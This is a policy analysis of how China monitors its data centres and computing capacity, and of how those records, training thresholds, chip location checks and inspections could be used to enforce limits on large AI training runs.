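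When two sites train one model, each usually works on its own share of the data. After every step they have to exchange their corrections to the model's parameters before continuing. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a step with 4 million tokens on 1,000 H100s, at 40% efficiency, takes:

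6 × 70 billion × 4 million ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 4.2 seconds

The exchange would take 11 seconds over a line of 100 gigabits per second, leaving the chips idle most of the time. At 800 gigabits per second it would take 1.4 seconds, and the developer could do much of it while the chips were still calculating. With 10,000 H100s the same step would take only 0.4 seconds, so the line would have to be even faster, or each step would have to cover more data. For a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the exchange would involve 4.8 terabytes and take 48 seconds even at 800 gigabits per second.

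Developers can reduce traffic between sites by compressing the corrections or letting each site work alone for many steps between exchanges, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computation. Chips that share the work of a single layer of the model exchange data too often to do so over long distances, so they must still be close together.

The Chinese trials are consistent with these limits. China Unicom's test over 300 kilometres and China Mobile's test with a 70-billion-parameter model both kept at least 95% of a single cluster's efficiency. Wang and Yang report that Huawei claims over 98% for its own long-distance optical equipment. None of these results comes from a training run on the scale of Grok 4's.

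Even so, joining two or three large sites with the same chips looks practical. Fast lines cost little compared with the accelerators, and 300 kilometres of fibre adds only about 3 milliseconds to a round trip. A developer with 30,000 accelerators at each of three sites might train a model that no single site could train in a reasonable time.

Joining the small centres that make up much of China's idle capacity would be harder. A developer would need 44 data centres of Jiangsu's average size to match 10,000 H100s. If each were available 99% of the time and they failed independently, all 44 would be available at once only 64% of the time. The developer could program the training run to continue when a site drops out, but would still have to manage different chips and owners, and the slowest site could hold up the others.

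Idle centres could add to training capacity more easily by taking over inference. Alibaba or Tencent, for example, could move some inference out of its best clusters and use the freed capacity for training. It would first have to adapt its models to the idle chips and trust their owners with its customers' data. If customers had used 80% of the accelerator-hours in CAICT's estimate instead of 36.8%, they would have gained the equivalent of 187,000 accelerators working all year. If each accelerator had a third of the computing power of an H100, as Huawei's older Ascend 910B does, these would equal about 62,000 H100s, or roughly three-quarters of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

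## Monitoring data centres: official reporting and outside evidence

Officials can send work to idle accelerators only if they know where China's accelerators are and who is using them. 人民邮电报 (2026), a telecom newspaper under MIIT, admits that China has lacked a clear inventory of its computing capacity and has been slow to monitor it. MIIT and the National Data Administration (NDA) are now building separate systems to collect this information automatically. Outsiders see little of this data and have to rely on satellite images, tenders and company statements.

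### From surveys to automatic reports

Officials used to rely on surveys, but in January 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told operators to register every data centre with more than 100 standard racks on MIIT's China Computing Power Platform, as part of a national count (上海市经济信息化委, 2025). A standard rack uses 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold was 250 kilowatts. That is enough to run about 200 H100s, and training a large model would require a much bigger site.

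The NDRC, MIIT and the NDA then ordered a joint survey. In *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), the Shanghai commission asked companies to describe their sites as they stood at midnight on 31 March 2025. Companies had to report the number of chips, the share of chips made in China, the share of racks filled, the design PUE and the share of renewable power. The survey included planned and unfinished centres. Companies could not normally change their answers afterwards, and the commission said it would trace errors and hold those responsible to account.

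The shared survey may explain why MIIT's and the NDA's national totals were so close that summer. It may also have found sites that officials had missed, which would help explain why the total doubled in the second half of the year. But a survey goes out of date quickly when capacity grows that fast.

In January 2026 MIIT ordered every province to monitor computing capacity automatically. According to 中国电子报 (2026), a newspaper under MIIT, the notice calls for a single national ledger covering all 31 provincial-level regions and the main computing companies by the end of 2026. The regions and companies join in two batches and report through the China Computing Power Platform.

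Zhu reported in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (2025) that the first ten regions, including Shanghai, Jiangsu and Qinghai, had connected their platforms during the pilot stage. All 31 regions had done so by September 2026, according to Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026).

The provinces therefore met the deadline more than three months early, but a connected province can still contain data centres that report nothing. MIIT has not announced what share of national capacity the system covers or whether all the main computing companies have joined. According to CCTV News, the ministry says the platform has collected billions of monitoring records. That many records can accumulate quickly, since a million accelerators sending one reading an hour would produce three billion in about four months.

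State media's summaries of the notice do not specify which figures operators must report or how often. They mention better checks on data quality but do not describe them. One city's technical rules are more specific.

### What data centres report in Xiamen

The coastal city of Xiamen set out its reporting format in *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025). Other places may ask for less, but the document shows how much a local government can collect. Operators report every day on:

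- the brand, model and speed of each accelerator, and the server that contains it
- each customer's name, registration number and industry
- the capacity each customer used that day, divided into Chinese and Nvidia chips
- each customer's use of accelerators, memory and network, hour by hour

They also upload their contracts, with the price and the start and end dates.

These reports can show whether rented chips are in use. The format's general figure for accelerator use measures only the share of computing capacity that customers have rented, so a centre that has rented out 50 of its 100 PFLOPS reports 50% even if the customers' programs are not running. The hourly readings measure the load on the chips.

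The format gives much less information about what the computing is used for. Each contract has one of 13 codes for fields such as transport, medicine and finance, but there is no code for training a model. Officials could still search the hourly readings for the long, steady use typical of training. If a developer had split a large training run among several front companies, matching start dates and patterns of use might reveal it.

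The format also makes it easy to misreport capacity. Operators enter each chip's speed without stating the length of the numbers it processes, and if the maker gives a range, they enter the maximum. Two sample entries list Huawei's Atlas 300T Pro and Atlas 300I Duo cards at the same speed, 280 trillion operations per second. By Huawei's specifications, the first card reaches that speed with 16-bit numbers, but the second does so only with 8-bit numbers and is half as fast at 16 bits. If real entries contained the same mistake, the city would overstate its capacity.

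The format also omits the speed of the connections between servers, so officials could count 10,000 accelerators in one centre without knowing whether they can train a model together. Each report carries a digital signature, which proves who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the operator told the truth.

### Two national platforms

The NDA's platform is meant to assign work to data centres as well as monitor them. 安 and 王 report that the agency's deputy head, Xia Bing, named both tasks among its priorities in August 2026.

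| | MIIT | NDA |
|---|---|---|
| System | China Computing Power Platform | Monitoring and scheduling platform for the national network |
| Who has joined | Platforms of all 31 provincial-level regions | More than 20 scheduling organisations |
| Capacity monitored | No figure announced | 1,450 EFLOPS in August 2026 |
| Assigning work | Marketplace with over 200 suppliers; national scheduling still to come | Could schedule 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 |

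The NDA's coverage has fallen behind construction. At the end of March 2026 its platform received data from 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of the national total, according to CGTN (2026). By late August it had reached 1,450, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). The national total in the NDA's series had meanwhile risen from about 1,880 EFLOPS in March to 2,400 in June. The platform therefore covered only about 60% of June's capacity:

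1,450 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 0.60

New centres may just need time to connect. But officials who want to detect large training runs most need data from the newest and biggest clusters, which may be the ones missing.

The NDA still calls its system a test platform. The national supercomputing network was among the organisations that joined in August, and it says it brings together 250,000 accelerators, according to 钛媒体. If each were a third as fast as an H100, their combined speed would equal that of about 83,000 H100s, though they are spread across many centres.

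An operator may now have to report to both systems and to MIIT's interconnection nodes, which are meant to collect operating data in real time under their construction plan. Officials could catch errors by comparing the systems' figures site by site, but separate reporting could also waste operators' time and produce two sets of numbers that nobody can reconcile.

### Shanghai offers customers in return for data

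Shanghai recruits companies for both systems together. In June 2026 its data bureau and telecom regulator issued *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), a joint call for partners for two platforms. One monitors and schedules computing capacity in the city, and the other is the Shanghai platform of the Yangtze River Delta's interconnection system.

A supplier that joins must connect its capacity, report its type and size, and offer a stable service to users in the city, normally for at least a year. In return, the authorities help it find customers and may give it money or other support. Users and technology companies can apply as well.

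Joining is voluntary, so the offer appeals most to companies with spare capacity. Shanghai will probably learn more about its idle chips this way than about its largest training runs. To track those runs, it would have to require reports from private clusters or use records that the owners cannot avoid creating.

### Records that other authorities already hold

Electricity records are the most useful of these, because data centres use almost no other energy. 中国电子报 names regular tests of backup diesel generators as the main exception. Meter readings can also expose a false report. Ten thousand of the accelerators in Huawei's CloudMatrix systems draw about 14.6 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If an operator reports that all of them are busy while the site draws 4 megawatts, some of the chips are idle or do not exist.

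Energy inspectors can check such figures on site. Under MIIT's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), companies first inspect themselves, then officials review the results and calculate the PUE from measurements. The 800-rack threshold in Shanghai's 2026 inspections is equivalent to about 2 megawatts. A cluster of ten thousand H100s needs over six times as much power, so inspectors should notice it.

Other records appear before a centre opens. Developers must state their expected energy use in an energy review and their maximum load when they apply for a grid connection. State-owned buyers publish tenders, which often specify the servers. Companies also need a telecom licence to rent capacity to the public, but not to run data centres for their own use.

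| Source | Existence | Size | Chip type | Rate of use | User | Purpose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey | Yes | Yes | Chinese-made share | Racks filled | No | No | Later changes |
| Automatic reports, as in Xiamen | Yes | Yes | Brand and model | Hourly | Direct customer | Broad field | Links between servers |
| Energy review or grid application | Yes | Planned power | No | No | Developer | Rarely | Whether the site fills up |
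| Electricity meter | Yes | Power drawn | No | Roughly | Account holder | No | Computing done per kilowatt-hour |
| Telecom licence | Operator only | Rarely | No | No | Operator | Rental | Companies' own clusters |
| Public tender | Planned | Often | Often | No | Buyer | Sometimes | Private purchases |
| Satellite image | Yes | Buildings and cooling | No | Rarely | No | No | Everything indoors |
| Company filing | Sometimes | Rarely by site | Rarely | No | Owner | Sometimes | Unlisted companies |

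None of these sources reliably shows whether a customer is training a model. The Chinese government could come close to finding out by combining them. It could use meter readings to identify the largest sites, automatic reports to identify the customers and chips, and inspectors to ask what the customers were running. But grid companies, planners, telecom regulators and city governments hold different parts of the record.

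### What outsiders can see

Foreign researchers have no access to the meters or the automatic reports, so they usually start with satellite images. These show when construction began, how many halls are finished and how much cooling equipment stands outside or on the roof. Substations and backup generators give a second indication of a site's power capacity.

Documents help to identify the equipment inside a data centre. A tender may give the number of servers, and a local permit may list the generators. Companies and local governments also often advertise large clusters, so outsiders know the claimed capacity of China Mobile's centre in Harbin and of the centre in Jiashan. Company filings are less useful for studying a single site because they usually give totals for the whole group.

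The best way to monitor a data centre depends on who owns it. State-owned operators publish more tenders, while listed companies disclose more about their finances. A private company that buys its servers quietly and rents an existing building may leave very little evidence.

### Sizing Huawei's site at Horinger

The best example of this kind of work on a Chinese site is Epoch AI's estimate, based partly on satellite images, of about 81,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The following calculation shows how power, chips and capacity are related at such a site. The error ranges are illustrative and are not Epoch AI's.

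Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, so the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Suppose that the cooling at Horinger implies a total of 180 megawatts. With the area's 2023 average PUE of 1.21, that leaves about 149 megawatts for computing:

180 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 149 megawatts

That is enough for about 266 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, at 559 kilowatts and 300 PFLOPS each, with 102,000 accelerators in all:

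266 × 300 PFLOPS ≈ 80 EFLOPS, or 81,000 H100 equivalents

This matches Epoch AI's estimate, but only because the example starts from a suitable amount of power. The same 149 megawatts could support very different amounts of computing:

| What the building contains | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix systems in half the space, no AI chips in the rest | 40,000 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix systems throughout | 81,000 |
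| Nvidia H100s throughout | 119,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 systems throughout | 187,000 |

Knowing who owns the site therefore matters more than a sharper image. Huawei is very unlikely to fill its own flagship site with Nvidia chips, which rules out the two highest figures. The lowest is much harder to rule out, because a cloud company also needs ordinary servers and may install cooling long before the accelerators arrive.

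The power estimate could be wrong too. If it were 30% too high or too low, a site full of Huawei systems would have between 57,000 and 105,000 H100 equivalents. If it were 30% too high and the site were only half full of accelerators, the figure would fall to 28,000. Between 28,000 and 105,000 H100 equivalents, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take from 17 months down to four and a half, at the 40% efficiency used earlier. Horinger would remain one of China's most important training sites even near the low end, but the range is too wide to help a rival much in predicting when Huawei could finish a model.

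Local statistics offer a partial check on Huawei's 80 EFLOPS, which would be two-thirds of the total that 廉 gives for all of Hohhot. That is possible, especially since the city's figure is older. Electricity data would be a better check. At full load the site would use about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and much lower consumption would point to empty halls or idle chips. The same kind of comparison cast doubt on Zhongwei's official capacity.

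### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

The targets that encourage local governments to overbuild also encourage them to report high numbers. Shenzhen's plan for 2024–2025, for example, set targets of 25 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity and 500,000 standard racks. Hohhot presents its total as proof that it has become China's "cloud valley".

Shenzhen at least specified 16-bit numbers for its AI target, which makes the result harder to inflate. Automatic reporting should also reduce exaggeration, but only if officials check the reports against meter readings and contracts.

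Operators with foreign chips, by contrast, have an incentive to under-report. A company that bought smuggled Nvidia accelerators would have to list each one under rules like Xiamen's, and a leak could lead American investigators to the supplier. The company might leave the chips out or report them under another model name. Beijing's preference for domestic chips gives companies another reason to hide them. Official totals could therefore be too high for ordinary local centres and too low for some of the best training clusters.

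Private clusters are a larger gap in the data than small local centres. Xiamen's format labels every pool of chips "public", so it seems to cover capacity for outside customers but not capacity that companies keep for their own use. MIIT's notice does cover the main computing companies, but the system's usefulness for overseeing advanced AI will depend largely on whether it includes the clusters where Alibaba and ByteDance train their models.

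Military sites are even harder for outsiders to assess. The published totals do not list them separately, and the 2025 survey in Shanghai went to telecom operators, cloud companies and other data-centre businesses. A large military cluster would need as much power and cooling as a civilian one, so satellites might reveal it. But probably no public tender or company announcement would identify the chips, and the armed forces could also rent capacity from a civilian operator.

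The law limits what officials can publish about individual companies. The NDA's rules for its survey of data resources, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), quote provisions of the Statistics Law that require respondents to answer truthfully and forbid anyone to disclose information that could identify them, or to use it for anything except statistics. These protections may encourage honest answers. But where they apply to computing surveys, a regulator would need an inspection or another legal basis before acting against a company.

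Officials also leave out details that would not identify anyone, such as how many of MIIT's 52 large facilities are much bigger than the minimum size. In April the NDA gave both the capacity connected to its platform and the share of the national total that this represented, but the August announcement gave only the capacity. The omission hid a fall in the share, though one omission does not establish a trend towards secrecy.

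## Using computing capacity to enforce limits on AI development

Chinese officials built their monitoring systems to fill idle data centres and save electricity, but the same records could help to enforce a limit on AI training. Such a limit might require developers to notify the government before a very large training run, test the model for dangerous abilities, or stay below a maximum agreed by several countries. To enforce any of these rules, a government would need a threshold measured in computing operations, a register of the clusters large enough to cross it, reports of large runs, a way to check those reports, and a penalty. China has much of the register and some ways to check reports, but it has no threshold and no law requiring developers to report training runs.

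### Training thresholds

A training threshold applies rules to a model based on the number of operations used to train it. This number is a crude guide to what the model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari explains in *Beyond Training* (2026). An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

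California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the law requires transparency and incident reports from developers and sets penalties of up to $1 million. A run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, and the largest fine would add less than 1%.

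*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. The table shows how long 10,000 H100s and Huawei's Horinger site would each take to reach some of these thresholds at 40% efficiency.

| Operations | Rule or proposal | 10,000 H100s | Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the strictest treaty proposal | 3 days | 9 hours |
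| 10^25 | EU law: safety evaluations | 29 days | 4 days |
| 10^26 | California law: transparency and incident reports | 290 days | 36 days |
| 10^27 | Ban in two other proposals | 8 years | 1 year |

A threshold of 10^25 operations, rather than 10^26, would cover many more Chinese sites. Ten thousand of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips could reach 10^25 in about three months but would need almost two and a half years to reach 10^26. Most of the 52 large facilities that MIIT counted could therefore probably reach the lower threshold if their chips were well connected. But that threshold would still miss some important models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train.

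### What Chinese law covers

Chinese AI rules mostly apply when a company offers a product to the public. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very large model and use it for its own research without being subject to the measures.

By the end of 2025, companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* explains that national standards for these services cover the security of training data and of the model. The rules therefore apply to training, but they don't depend on how much computation the developer used.

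Some newer rules depend on the number of users instead. According to a University of Cologne blog, providers of AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional relationships) need a security assessment when they launch a service, make a major technical change, or pass either 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Counting users makes sense for protecting consumers, but a model that could help design a weapon is dangerous even with very few users.

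China increased its oversight of AI in 2026 but still set no training threshold. The revised Cybersecurity Law includes an article on AI requiring the state to strengthen risk prevention and supervision. It sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In April, MIIT and other departments issued trial measures for ethics reviews, which cover the controllability of AI and the selection of training data (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*). These reviews are probably the closest thing China has to a safety check before training.

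The CAC also penalised apps for breaking its rules on labelling AI-generated content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, extending it to AI agents and open-source models. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the framework began as a "toolbox" for managing risks, not as binding law.

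A general AI law could fill the gap. The national legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft, and the NDRC promised progress on it in July 2026, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). Three groups of scholars have written their own drafts. One would give special attention to supervising "critical AI" and penalise violations, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). The legislature could adopt a similar category and define it partly by training computation.

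| What a limit needs | What China has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in operations | Nothing | A number in law |
| Register of large clusters | MIIT's and the NDA's monitoring platforms | Possibly private clusters; connection speeds in the Xiamen format |
| Reports of large runs | Registration of public AI services | Notice before or during training |
| A way to check | Energy inspections and, in places like Xiamen, hourly chip use | A check on what the chips compute |
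| Penalty | Penalties under energy, statistics and product rules | A penalty for an unreported run |

The powers are also divided among agencies. MIIT and the NDA collect the data on computing clusters, while the CAC oversees AI services. A rule limiting AI training would have to give one body both the data and the authority to stop a training run.

Safety tests would be easier to add. A speaker from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, said in *AI Policy in China* that regulators could add tests for biological-weapons risks to the self-assessments that developers already submit. A state-backed testing institution has expanded its benchmark to cover risks from the most advanced models, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. But the CAC would learn of a model only when the company wanted to release it, so testing during training would require a new rule that companies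 report models they are still training.

### Following one large run through the records

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s, at 40% efficiency:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The servers would draw about 12.5 megawatts, and an efficient site would draw roughly 14 megawatts in total. The site would use close to 100 million kilowatt-hours over the whole run. Huawei's CloudMatrix systems would need about 18 megawatts to reach the same speed, not counting cooling.

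Chinese officials could hardly miss a site like this. It would have the power capacity of about 5,000 standard racks, 50 times the level at which Shanghai told operators in 2025 to register. Officials would see the expected load in its energy review and grid application, and would then see heavy, fairly steady use on its electricity meter for more than nine months. If the developer rented the chips in a city with rules like Xiamen's, officials would also have the developer's name, the chip model and hourly readings of chip use.

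None of these records would show what the developer was training. They also wouldn't prove that it was training anything, since running a popular chatbot can also keep 10,000 chips busy for months.

Officials could still narrow the search by adding up each customer's accelerator-hours. The 70 million hours in this run would be about 5% of all the hours customers used in 2025, by CAICT's count. A simple program could flag the developer after 29 days, when the run's total computation crossed the European threshold. Officials would then have to ask what the chips were doing, ideally under a law that required a truthful answer.

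A Chinese register would miss training abroad, as well as any developer that trained on its own chips and did not report their use. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites people in the industry who said that China's most advanced training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which developers reach through partners abroad. If that is right, the register would miss many of the training runs that matter most. The American government may learn about some of them from licence applications under its November rule.

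### Checking where chips are

Location checks are closer to wide use than the other verification proposals. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. Verification could rely on inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips ("pings"), according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

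In one common design for pings, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply with a code that only it can produce. Given the speed of signals in optical fibre, a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays.

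Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the records in its audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, around half a percent of the world's AI accelerators.

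American chipmakers have objected to making such checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. In November the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

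In China, chip tracking raises fears of espionage and remote shutdown. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Even if Beijing dropped that objection, checks on American chips would not cover Huawei's, so they would apply to a smaller share of China's computing capacity as Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's. An agreement between the two countries would need similar features in Chinese chips, and each government would have to trust equipment that the other had helped to design.

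### Inspecting clusters and training records

Under most treaty proposals, governments would declare their large clusters, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and check how operators use them. This requires little new technology, but inspectors would need access to some of the most commercially and militarily sensitive buildings in both countries.

China's existing registers would work better for some of these proposals than for others. The strictest would cover every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, but Shanghai's 2025 registration threshold is equivalent to about 200 H100s. Another proposal would ban clusters faster than 10 EFLOPS. Horinger has about 80 EFLOPS, so Huawei would have to split up or shut down most of the site. A third proposal would set the limit at 100 EFLOPS, which would allow the site to stay as it is.

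Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the hardest part of enforcing limits through computing capacity is finding clusters that a government has not declared. Sites with about 10,000 H100 chips, which draw some 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable from satellite images if nobody is hiding them. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because factories and cryptocurrency mines can also draw 10 megawatts around the clock.

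The example cluster is therefore only just large enough for foreign satellites to find reliably. This detection threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if it tried.

An inspector who has found the chips still has to learn what they are doing. One proposal is for developers to keep a record that others can check:

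1. The developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each saved state.
2. After the run, the inspector picks some intervals at random.
3. The developer provides the saved states and training data for those intervals.
4. The inspector repeats that part of the training on trusted chips and compares the results with the fingerprints.

Repeating 1% of the example run would take 10^24 operations, or 29 days on 1,000 H100s. The inspector would probably need the same type of chip as the developer, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The developer would also have to let someone use its training data and unfinished model, which are trade secrets. The record covers only the runs the developer declares, so the inspector would also have to find out what the cluster was doing the rest of the time.

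In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose combining such records with inspectors, cameras, and devices outside the chips that measure power and network traffic. If one method fails, another may still detect a violation. Parts of this system are still at the research stage. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest problem for these two countries.

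### Arguments that thresholds are losing force

Better algorithms gradually make any fixed threshold less effective. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, and the example cluster could train it in 37 days instead of 290. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up, but they would have to monitor many more sites, including ones too small to find from space.

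More computation during inference has a similar effect, because a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Ansari writes that with enough extra inference computation, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24, and that no existing threshold covers inference.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that many techniques for using more computation during inference eventually stop helping, so a model like GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more. It suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models that have been trained further to benefit from heavy inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers having cloud companies count all computation, including inference, but acknowledges that this would be more intrusive because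 someone would have to learn what customers were doing.

China might find it easier than most countries to use computing capacity to enforce limits on AI development. Its product rules already apply when a company releases a model, and reports like Xiamen's show each customer's use by the hour. Companies' internal use of models would remain a gap. Ansari finds that no method of overseeing inference is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, so these tools would be much more useful to the Chinese government for supervising Chinese companies than to the US government for supervising the Chinese government.

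Developers may also spread training over many sites. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that they have already trained a 32-billion-parameter model across a loose worldwide network, though Alibaba's largest model has 75 times as many parameters. Regulators can respond by counting linked sites as one, as the American rule of November does, and by tracking chips as well as buildings. China therefore has a reason to keep medium-sized centres on the register, even though none could train a leading model alone.

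Given these arguments, a training threshold should not be the only safeguard. Officials can still use it to decide which few developers to question and test first, and no other measure is available so early.

### Chinese and American positions on limits

Neither China nor the United States has publicly backed a limit on AI training. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). There seems to be no public account of a November meeting.

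Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

Chinese officials and experts discuss severe risks from AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the 2025 version of the government's safety framework. The regulator raised loss of control again in September 2026, along with the use of AI in biology, according to *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). A scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai has argued that China should treat existential risks from AI as a matter of national security (*AI Safety in China #20*).

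This concern has not led Beijing to support international control of computing capacity. It prefers to work through the United Nations and a World AI Cooperation Organization that it has proposed, though *AI Safety in China #23* says there are still few details about the organization. A report co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also gives the UN the central role in managing risks from advanced AI, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

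American export controls make computing limits harder for Beijing to accept. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. American policy includes location checks, customer lists and limits on chip performance as ways to restrict China, so Chinese officials have good reason to suspect a safety proposal that uses the same tools. The controls also encourage a separate Chinese chip industry, which would make China's chips harder for outsiders to count.

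Supporters of export controls can reply that the controls limit how many large Chinese clusters would need monitoring and give Washington something to offer in negotiations. Unlike export controls, a shared cap on training would restrict American companies first. Training the American model Grok 4 already took about five times as many operations as California's threshold.

*Local detours on a narrow path* warns that treaties relying on independent national regulators may fail in China, where the political system does not aim for regulatory independence. A Chinese agency would enforce a limit only as long as the party leadership wanted it to, so the United States would need evidence of compliance from another source.

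*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests that China could make its appeals for cooperation more credible by passing binding rules at least as strong as California's. Beijing could do this without American consent or foreign inspectors. It would need to set a computing threshold, require developers to report training runs above it, including those abroad, and have MIIT check the reports against its records of clusters. The American government, which has had no national reporting rule for training since January 2025, could take a similar step.
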